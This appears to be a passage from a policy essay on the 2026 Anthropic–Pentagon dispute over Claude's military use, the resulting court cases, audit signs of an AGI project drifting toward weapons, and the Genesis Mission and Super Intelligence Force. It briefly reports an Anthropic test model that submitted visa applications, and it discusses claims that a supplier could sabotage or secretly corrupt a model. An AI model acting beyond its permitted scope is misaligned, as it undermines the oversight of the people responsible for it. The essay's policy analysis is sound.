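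Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for limits on the military use of Claude in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to surveillance mainly on the grounds that AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

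Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but would not let a supplier hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic endangered national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

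The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If both sides meant what they said, they were mostly arguing about who had the authority to rule out a use.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, which an officer under attack might not have time to do. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

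### The government's measures

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a caterer on an Army base from using Claude to do its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose this ban.

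The official justification came afterward, in a four-page memo dated March 2 in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, as Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

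The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report recounted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. By September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the Pentagon was preparing to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Officials were also introducing frontier models tuned for military use.

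### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts on March 9. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
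| First ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Reason for the designation, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. She read the first law as aimed at covert sabotage, not open bargaining over a contract. She also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. Once Claude runs on military systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly corrupt a future model.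 The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the law required hostile intent. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

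Judge Lin had described what seem to be the same incidents as much less serious. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin's account is more convincing on the facts, but the appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable under a broader law.

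The majority's reasoning about training matters most for a government AGI project. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterward. A military customer that accepts this reasoning will want to control the training, which a government project would let it do.

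On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials warned in a brief that the decision would threaten all defense contractors. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the Pentagon might now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

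Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's rehearing request, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

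The court does not appear to have decided by December 2026. Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation and the related orders, but the second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

### The case for each side

The government holds that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use their equipment, within laws that Congress passes and courts enforce. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Separate rules from each supplier would also be hard to follow, since a commander using software from four companies might have to remember four lists of prohibited uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created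 when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

Anthropic holds that a developer may decline uses it judges unsafe or harmful to democracy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His position is strongest on autonomous weapons, because a developer knows a lot about where its model fails and can state those limits without taking over military decisions.

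The argument is weaker on surveillance, because Congress normally decides whether the law has fallen behind technology. But "lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds. The Pentagon's requirement for human judgment over the use of force comes from its own directive, which a defense secretary can change. Officials can also rely for years on a secret reading of the law that turns out to be wrong, as the National Security Agency did when it collected Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the collection.

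Both principles can usually hold at once, because a company can refuse to sell and the government can buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help with such a switch. The principles conflict when the government wants one company's product badly enough to compel the company to supply it, or when no other supplier is good enough. Hegseth raised the first possibility by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, though he never carried out the threat.

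### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July, the company published principles that describe three limits in its defense contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The limits rule out mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to give up.

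It's unclear why the Pentagon would accept these limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for insisting on them. The wording of OpenAI's contract may leave the Pentagon more room to decide what counts as a violation. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, the contract also allows any lawful use, so its limits may mostly restate existing law and policy. Amodei suspected something similar and called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press, though he was criticizing a rival that had just won the business. Judge Lin's findings suggest another explanation, that officials objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its arguing for them in public.

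Much less is known about Google and xAI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This suggests that Google and xAI had accepted the clause or at least hadn't fought it, but Hegseth was bargaining and had reason to exaggerate. Some employees sided with Anthropic, much as Google employees had opposed Maven. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees wrote in a personal capacity.

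### A project with no outside supplier

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for a general model with no limits except the law, so that it could decide on uses later. A government AGI project would probably receive the same request.

Michael was more specific about those uses on November 20, when he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. He described broader restrictions than the two in Judge Lin's account, possibly because he had Anthropic's stricter commercial policy in mind. Still, his remarks are good evidence that military officials would ask a program for help with weapons, though weaker evidence that weapons would come first, because the Pentagon has also wanted AI for intelligence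 and office work.

Inside a government project, a disagreement like this one would be between an official and a superior who could replace them. The project would have no commercial customers to rely on instead, and probably no contract to take to court. Its staff could resign, as some of Google's did, but secrecy rules might stop them from explaining why, and most of their colleagues might never learn enough to sign a protest letter. The public knows what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic largely because the company could publish its refusal and sue. Limits on a government project would have to come mainly from Congress.

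The dispute is a poor guide to how harshly other governments would react. It involved one administration, and if Judge Lin is right, anger at public criticism explains much of the response. A different defense secretary might simply have let the contract end. The record also does not show that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

It also can't settle whether scientists inside a government project would have more influence than a supplier outside it. Government scientists sometimes have had more. For example, scientists at the government's weapons laboratories developed and promoted electronic locks for nuclear weapons, although some officers disliked the locks.

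## Signs that a research program is turning toward weapons

Staff in a government AGI project probably couldn't publish their objections and sue, as Anthropic did. Anyone checking whether the project was turning toward weapons would therefore have to look at its ordinary records, such as budgets, test results and computing logs.

A program is turning toward weapons if a growing share of its effort, authority or measures of success serves weapons or intelligence uses beyond its stated mission. Effort means money, staff time and computing power. Authority means the power to order or reject work. These can change separately, so a project might spend only 5% of its money on military tools and still let a general decide when each model is finished.

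This section covers only drift toward weapons, but in a project that Congress created for military superiority, the same records would show how far weapons had become the main product. In either case, someone has to record the share of military work at the start, because a project that begins at 40% and stays there has not turned toward weapons.

Deciding what counts as military effort is also hard. Training the general model is the most expensive job, but it serves every user, so any split of its cost between civilian and military uses would mostly reflect the auditors' assumptions. Auditors would do better to count the work staff do afterward to adapt, test and run the model for particular users.

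| Sign | What to measure | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Money moves from research to products | Share of spending in each budget category | Budget offices, appropriations committees |
| Military officials take over decisions | Signatures on requirements and milestones | The program office |
| Tests reward attacks | Share of the score from offensive tasks, and what follows a high score | Research and evaluation teams |
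| More work becomes secret | Share of staff hours on classified tasks, and the reasons for secrecy | The security office |
| Researchers stop publishing | Papers per researcher, by topic | Anyone with access to journals |
| Staff come from military work or leave for it | Previous and next employers, by job | The personnel office, and partly the public |
| Military users get computers first | Computing hours and waiting times, by user | Data center operators |
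| Military teams escape safety rules | Number, length and purpose of exemptions | The safety office |

### Money and signatures

As a Defense Department project came closer to a product for the armed forces, its funding would move from the science categories, 6.1 to 6.3, toward the later ones. But the whole department's spending has been shifting that way. Its funding for applied research fell by 17.7% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while its total research budget fell by only 4.6%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*. For fiscal 2026 the department proposed cutting basic research by 16.2% and applied research by 7.2%, with almost no change in the total. Auditors would therefore need to compare any shift in the project's funding with the shift across the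 department.

Secrecy could make the figures misleading. Classified research can appear under category 6.7, which the center's *Department of Defense research, development, test, and evaluation categorization* labels "Not R&D". An AGI project that became secret could disappear from the government's research statistics while its spending grew. Some research money also comes from outside the annual defense bill. In its fiscal 2026 request, the Pentagon counted on $37 billion for research from a separate 2025 budget law, according to the Congressional Research Service. An Energy Department program such as the Genesis Mission wouldn't use the Pentagon's codes, so auditors would have to look for money moving from the department's science offices to the part that manages nuclear weapons.

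The signatures on a program's requirements and milestone approvals are probably better evidence of a turn toward weapons than its budget codes. If officers from military commands sign a growing share of these documents, they are gaining control of the work, however it is classified in the budget. A military user may still want something harmless, as the users of ARPA's seismographs did. Reading the requirement will often settle the question, since a request to repair the Pentagon's own networks is quite different from a request to break into someone else's.

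The Pentagon itself has trouble keeping track of such requests. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, has little guarantee that the projects the armed services fund themselves match his priorities. The Air Force could presumably pay an AGI project for weapons work that nobody in Michael's office had planned, so auditors would need to see the services' contracts as well as the project's own budget.

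### What the tests reward

Developers improve a model on whatever their tests measure, so a change in the tests can come before any change in the model. A cybersecurity test might give points for finding and repairing flaws, or for taking control of a network. If the share of points given for attacks rises from a tenth to half, the staff have a reason to make the model better at attacking, even if nobody has ordered them to.

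Safety researchers use many of the same tests as weapons programs. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AGI project to develop "limit evals", which would check whether a model could cause large-scale damage, for example by guiding an amateur through designing and using a biological weapon. A weapons program might want the same information. Under her plan, a high score would require the project to stop until it had effective protections, whereas the managers of a weapons program would count it as a success. To tell the two apart, auditors need to read a project's rules for milestones as well as its test questions.

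A fairly strong sign that the project was turning toward weapons would be staff starting to send reports of dangerous abilities to a military command before the project's board saw them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending these reports to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a team that estimates risks.

### Secrecy and publication

An increase in classified work is hard to interpret, because even a project that only developed medicines would have to protect its model weights from theft. The reasons for the secrecy are a better sign than the amount. Keeping the training method secret makes the model harder to copy, while keeping its users and tasks secret is more likely to protect a military or intelligence operation. This test is imperfect, since a civilian project might also hide its users so that spies don't know whom to approach.

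Measuring the secret share requires a reliable total, which the Pentagon has lacked in the past. In 2022 GAO found that the department's inventory of its AI work left out classified activities. Officials promised to address this in later phases.

Publication is the only sign in the table that outsiders can measure without anyone's permission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The same silence would have been weaker evidence a year earlier, because American physicists had begun holding back papers in 1940 as a precaution against Germany, before President Roosevelt approved a bomb project.

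A similar silence would be less informative today because frontier laboratories already keep their best methods private. A change in the subjects a project publishes on might still be worth noticing. If the project kept publishing on proteins and batteries but stopped publishing on software flaws, concern about theft of the model wouldn't explain the change well, since all the papers would come from the same model.

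### People, computers and exemptions

A project that hired many people from the armed forces and intelligence agencies might be preparing to work for them, or it might just need people who already had security clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members among people who have tested defense technology, including at DARPA, because they know how to judge whether a system is safe. The job a recruit takes matters most, so a former weapons tester who reviews safety evidence is a much weaker sign than one who decides what the next model should do. Departures are also informative, especially if researchers from the civilian teams leave and the managers don't replace them.

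The allocation of computing time is harder to explain away. When a data center is full, giving one user an hour takes it from another, so the logs show which work managers treated as urgent. Auditors could compare how long a cancer team and a cyber team wait for the same number of chips. A short burst of military use may have a good explanation, such as an attack on the country's power grid, but permanent priority for military work is a more serious sign.

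Exemptions from safety rules are so common in military AI that treating them as a sign of a turn toward weapons would produce many false alarms. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on October 14, 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said the requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. The principles, which come from a 2021 memo, aren't binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

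These ten projects were military from the start, so their record can't show that exemptions lead to weapons. But it suggests that staff depart from safety guidance for ordinary reasons, such as haste or a lack of expert help. Haste is also official policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". An AGI project under such a policy might exempt every team, which would be less suspicious than granting a targeting team an exemption and refusing the same request from a medical team.

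A low count of exemptions can be misleading if nobody is tracking them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 actions in its plan were unfinished in April. Its working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. There is no evidence that anyone meant to weaken oversight.

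### An example with invented figures

Suppose that 30% of projects like this one drift toward weapons. An auditor notices that the share of classified work has grown, which happens in 60% of drifting projects and 30% of the others. The auditor then learns that the project has adopted as its milestones military acceptance tests, which a military user uses to decide whether to take delivery. This happens in 50% of drifting projects and 5% of the others. The table applies these invented figures to 2,000 imaginary projects.

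| Projects | Drifting | Not drifting | Chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| With more classified work | 360 | 420 | 46% |
| With more classified work and military acceptance tests | 180 | 21 | 90% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. The odds of drift start at 3 to 7. More classified work is twice as likely with drift as without it, and the acceptance tests are ten times as likely, so the odds become 3 × 2 × 10 to 7, or 60 to 7. That is a probability of about 90%.

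An auditor who raised the alarm over classified work alone would be wrong more than half the time, since 420 of the 780 projects with that sign aren't drifting toward weapons. The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the auditor then looked for military acceptance tests and found none, the chance of drift would fall from 46% to about 31%, close to what it was before the auditor found classified work.

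The 90% figure assumes that, among drifting projects and among the others, having one sign doesn't make the other more or less likely. This could easily be false. A project that moved to a military base for protection might adopt the base's secrecy rules and testing procedures together without changing its purpose. Suppose every project with acceptance tests, drifting or not, also has more classified work. Then 300 drifting projects and 70 others show both signs, and the chance of drift is 81%. This is the same as the chance based on the tests alone, so the classified work adds no evidence. If the signs overlap completely only in projects that aren't drifting, the chance is 72%.

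The error from treating related signs as independent grows with the number of signs. If eight signs were independent and each was twice as likely in a program drifting toward weapons as in one that was not, seeing all eight would raise the probability of drift from 30% to 99%. But a single decision to improve security could increase classified work, reduce publication and bring in staff with clearances, so an auditor should count those three signs as little more than one.

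The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 10% of such projects drift, the same two signs imply a 69% probability of drift instead of 90%. We can't estimate the real rates from DARPA's history, because only a few cases are well documented and many of the secret ones are missing. The calculation is still useful for comparing signs. An auditor would learn far more from finding out whether a project has military acceptance tests than from another report on how much of its work is secret.

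### Early signs and how managers can game them

Budget figures are a late sign, because officials prepare a request many months before Congress provides the money. Acceptance tests come even later, when there is already something to deliver and a military user waiting for it. Within days, managers can change a program's tests, the order of its computing queue or the people who approve its requirements. These early changes are easier to reverse, but many will turn out not to indicate a shift toward weapons.

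An overseer could ask for more as the signs get stronger. A weak early sign would justify requesting documents or interviewing staff. Military acceptance tests in a project with a civilian mission would justify asking Congress to decide whether it wants a weapons program.

Managers who know what auditors measure can manipulate those measures. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programs, warned in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a measure, the more people distort it. After the Mansfield Amendment, Pentagon officials said the right phrases could make almost any research look military. Managers could just as easily make military research look civilian, for example by calling an attack tool "resilience testing". A project that classified everything on its first day would never show an increase in secrecy, and it could publish a few extra medical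 papers to keep its publication count steady.

Signatures and computing logs are harder to fake because the military user needs real authority and machine time. Auditors could also check a random sample of computing jobs against their labels. It would help if the auditors didn't run the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes this separation for estimates of catastrophic risk, so that managers' wish to proceed doesn't influence the estimates. The same reasoning applies to evidence of drift toward weapons.

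### What overseers can see in secret programs

The Pentagon puts its most closely guarded work in special access programs, which admit fewer people than ordinary secret programs do. Under the U.S. Code, it must notify the armed services and appropriations committees and wait 30 days before starting one. It also had to send annual reports on each program's purpose, cost and major milestones, in which the committees could have noticed military acceptance tests, but according to a note printed with the law, that duty ended on December 31, 2021. The committees can still ask for the same details before they approve money. The defense secretary can also withhold sensitive details from a report and give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and defense subcommittee, at most twelve people.

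Inspectors general, the auditors inside each department, can normally demand records and take complaints from staff. But U.S. law lets the defense secretary stop an audit that needs intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other information whose release would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must explain the decision within 30 days after that. Congress would at least learn of the blocked audit, though not what the auditors would have found.

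The energy secretary's power is narrower than the defense secretary's. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, it covers certain restricted nuclear information and intelligence, and the secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days. Most records of an AGI project would contain neither, unless the staff trained the model on nuclear secrets or built it for intelligence work. An inspector general could therefore probably see more of an AGI project in the Energy Department than in the Defense Department.

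GAO's access depends heavily on which agency it is examining. *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2024) describes a 2011 intelligence directive that generally denies GAO access to information about intelligence collection, analysis and funding. Under a CIA rule that applies the directive, the CIA sends such information directly to the intelligence committee that requested it, even if the committee had told GAO to collect it. The committee therefore loses the help of GAO, which has more staff with top-level clearances than both intelligence committees have employees.

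McClanahan, a lawyer who specializes in government secrecy, says the directive leaves GAO with basically nothing to investigate. That is slightly overstated, since the head of GAO testified in 2018 that the office had been able to review intelligence agencies' buildings and contract management. For an AGI project, such a review could show how much an intelligence agency paid and which data center it used, but not what it asked the model to do.

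The Pentagon has been more open. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* describes a 2010 rule that let GAO staff with the right clearance into special access programs, if the office in charge agreed after consulting committee leaders. Congress had fought for years for better oversight of these programs. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) reports that some reviewers had struggled to get access in time and that the Air Force and Navy had not fully followed the reporting rules. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) describes a continuing trend toward more oversight and attributes it partly to pressure from Congress.

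Auditors might be too slow even with full access. The October 2026 review began with a request in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO published its finding about the working council more than a year after the council had resumed meeting. An AGI project could train and replace several models in that time.

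Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report every quarter, whenever the computing power used for a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Teams could also report every new user or purpose, which would be much more useful for detecting drift toward weapons. She doubts that GAO or an ordinary inspector general has enough technical expertise to examine the project's safety work, and suggests a special inspector general like the ones Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Such an office would be most useful for judging the test suites, since any competent auditor can read a signature or a computing log.

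The project's own researchers would probably notice a turn toward weapons before any auditor did. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to have a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. But the existing contractor protection she discusses covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher whose medical team had lost its computers to a weapons-targeting team might have no such danger or crime to report. The rules would have to list a departure from the project's mission as a valid complaint.

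## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force as test cases

By December 2026 the United States government had ordered three things that might look like the start of a national AGI project. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The Super Intelligence Force is a temporary group of officials who coordinate AI policy. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires a Pentagon committee on AGI. Public records are enough to establish how military each was at the start and to check a few of the signs of a turn toward weapons.

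### What Trump ordered the Energy Department to do

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that begins much like the proposals for an AGI project. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he described a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. ExecutiveGov reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission that day to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

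The Genesis Mission aims to apply AI to scientific discovery. Trump told the energy secretary to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories, where researchers would train models for particular scientific fields. He named six priorities: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors.

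The order doesn't mention AGI. A model that predicts how a new alloy will behave under heat could be very valuable and still be useless for questions about law or war, so Genesis could succeed without bringing AGI closer. It might help indirectly, because Trump also asked for agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and Aschenbrenner expected automated research to lead to superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner meant research on AI itself, which isn't one of the order's six fields.

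Trump also required the secretary to report every year on measures including scientific advances, publications, prototypes, student participation and commercial uses. None of these involves delivering anything to a military command. According to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, the department's own goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research. That goal is much harder to measure than a Moon landing, so managers will have some freedom to choose what counts as success.

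Civilians lead the Genesis Mission. The energy secretary carries out the executive order, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, heads the effort (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). All 17 of the department's national laboratories take part, and the mission has 24 outside and laboratory partners, including universities and companies (Cummings, 2026, *DOE Unveils 26 AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission, Signs 24 Partners*). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, is also involved (Department of Energy, 2026, slides).

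### Nuclear weapons on the list of challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy announced 26 research challenges for Genesis. The first few in its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* are about manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology, critical minerals and cheaper nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International counted seven challenges on civil nuclear development and three, or 12% of the list, on nuclear weapons and deterrence.

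Weapons were a small part of Genesis's list, but they were part of the program from the beginning. Those three challenges therefore don't show that it drifted within three months, even though none of Trump's six fields was weapons. Trump gave stronger national security as one of the program's purposes and called its computers the American Science and Security Platform. The department's laboratories have designed nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and it would have been surprising if they had kept the new tools away from that work. In Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*, Brandon Williams, the under secretary for nuclear security, mentions "modernizing our nuclear deterrent" as one use of AI.

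The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a longer list, includes several security challenges near the end. One covers the design and production of nuclear weapons. Others cover tracing nuclear material to its source, detecting the spread of nuclear weapons and responding to nuclear threats, which are closer to ARPA's work on detecting nuclear tests than to making bombs. "Software Understanding for National Security" is harder to classify because it could be used to repair software or to attack it.

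The list of challenges can also change without a vote in Congress. The energy secretary must review it every year with the science adviser, and other agencies can propose their own challenges. Someone who wanted Genesis to work on weapons would probably start by changing the list.

### The money

Genesis is tiny compared with the Manhattan Project, which its publicity invokes. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the department had awarded $320 million to develop the platform and invited applications for another $294 million for teams working on the challenges. Together that is about 3% of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2008 dollars, and 0.2% of $300 billion, the annual cost that Harris and Harris expected their superintelligence project to exceed.

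Most of this money came from the department's ordinary budget, but some came from a 2025 budget law that provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA. The NNSA's 43% share of that fund is much larger than its three challenges would suggest. Not all of that share is for weapons, because the NNSA also works on nonproliferation and naval reactors. Still, counting challenges probably understates how much of the effort serves the nuclear arsenal.

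Trump's fiscal 2027 budget request does not include money specifically for Genesis. It asks for $1.97 billion for AI across the Department of Energy, 122% more than the year before, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept of Energy Budget Request*. The request includes $1.2 billion in AI funding to support seven supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, two laboratories that do mostly civilian research.

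The rest of the request looks more like a shift toward weapons. The Department of Energy requested $32.8 billion for the NNSA, up 29% and equal to 61% of the department's whole request, while its Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, or 13%. These totals suggest that the department as a whole would move money from science to weapons. They are weak evidence about Genesis, because the White House justified the NNSA increase by the need to produce and modernize nuclear weapons, while much of the new AI money would go to civilian laboratories. Congress also doesn't have to follow the request.

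### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force has a misleading name. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, five days after ordering agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official writing, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains. The Force therefore deals with AI in general. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which is almost the same goal of leadership that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission set for AGI in 2024. But the Force won't operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

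Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had negotiated with Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Intelligence and defense officials hold two of the four leading posts, which is roughly what securitization theory would predict for a body created to keep a national lead.

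Clayton's and Kupor's reasons fit too. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that "we need to win". Curi describes two camps in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight of AI models, while David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Michael worry that regulation would slow development. In her account, the camps disagree about how closely to supervise private companies, and neither is asking for a government project to build AI.

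### What the Force had done by December

According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from that date to report to Trump and Wiles. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. By early December the White House had released accounts of the Force's meetings, but these contained plans and deadlines and no findings.

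At the first meeting, the leaders commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and divided their work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists committees on critical infrastructure under Kupor, law enforcement under Ferguson, and reporting and response under Michael. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the leaders didn't discuss new laws or rules.

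Michael's committee has the closest connection to weapons. He is to design the system through which AI companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what its maker forbids). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, and that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. It is sensible for a government to want early warning, but a description of a working jailbreak or a new way into a network would also interest an offensive cyber unit, so it matters whether civilian officials or a military command would see these reports first.

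On December 3 the Force's members met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department's own task force will be its main contact with Clayton's group and will coordinate cases of AI misuse. These arrangements are based on the assumption that private companies will keep building frontier AI and that the government will supervise them.

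The government has few people to do the supervising. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials also said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The stop in publishing is weak evidence of military work, because staff departures and the lack of a permanent director could explain it just as well, and the center tests models but doesn't build them.

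### The Pentagon's AGI committee

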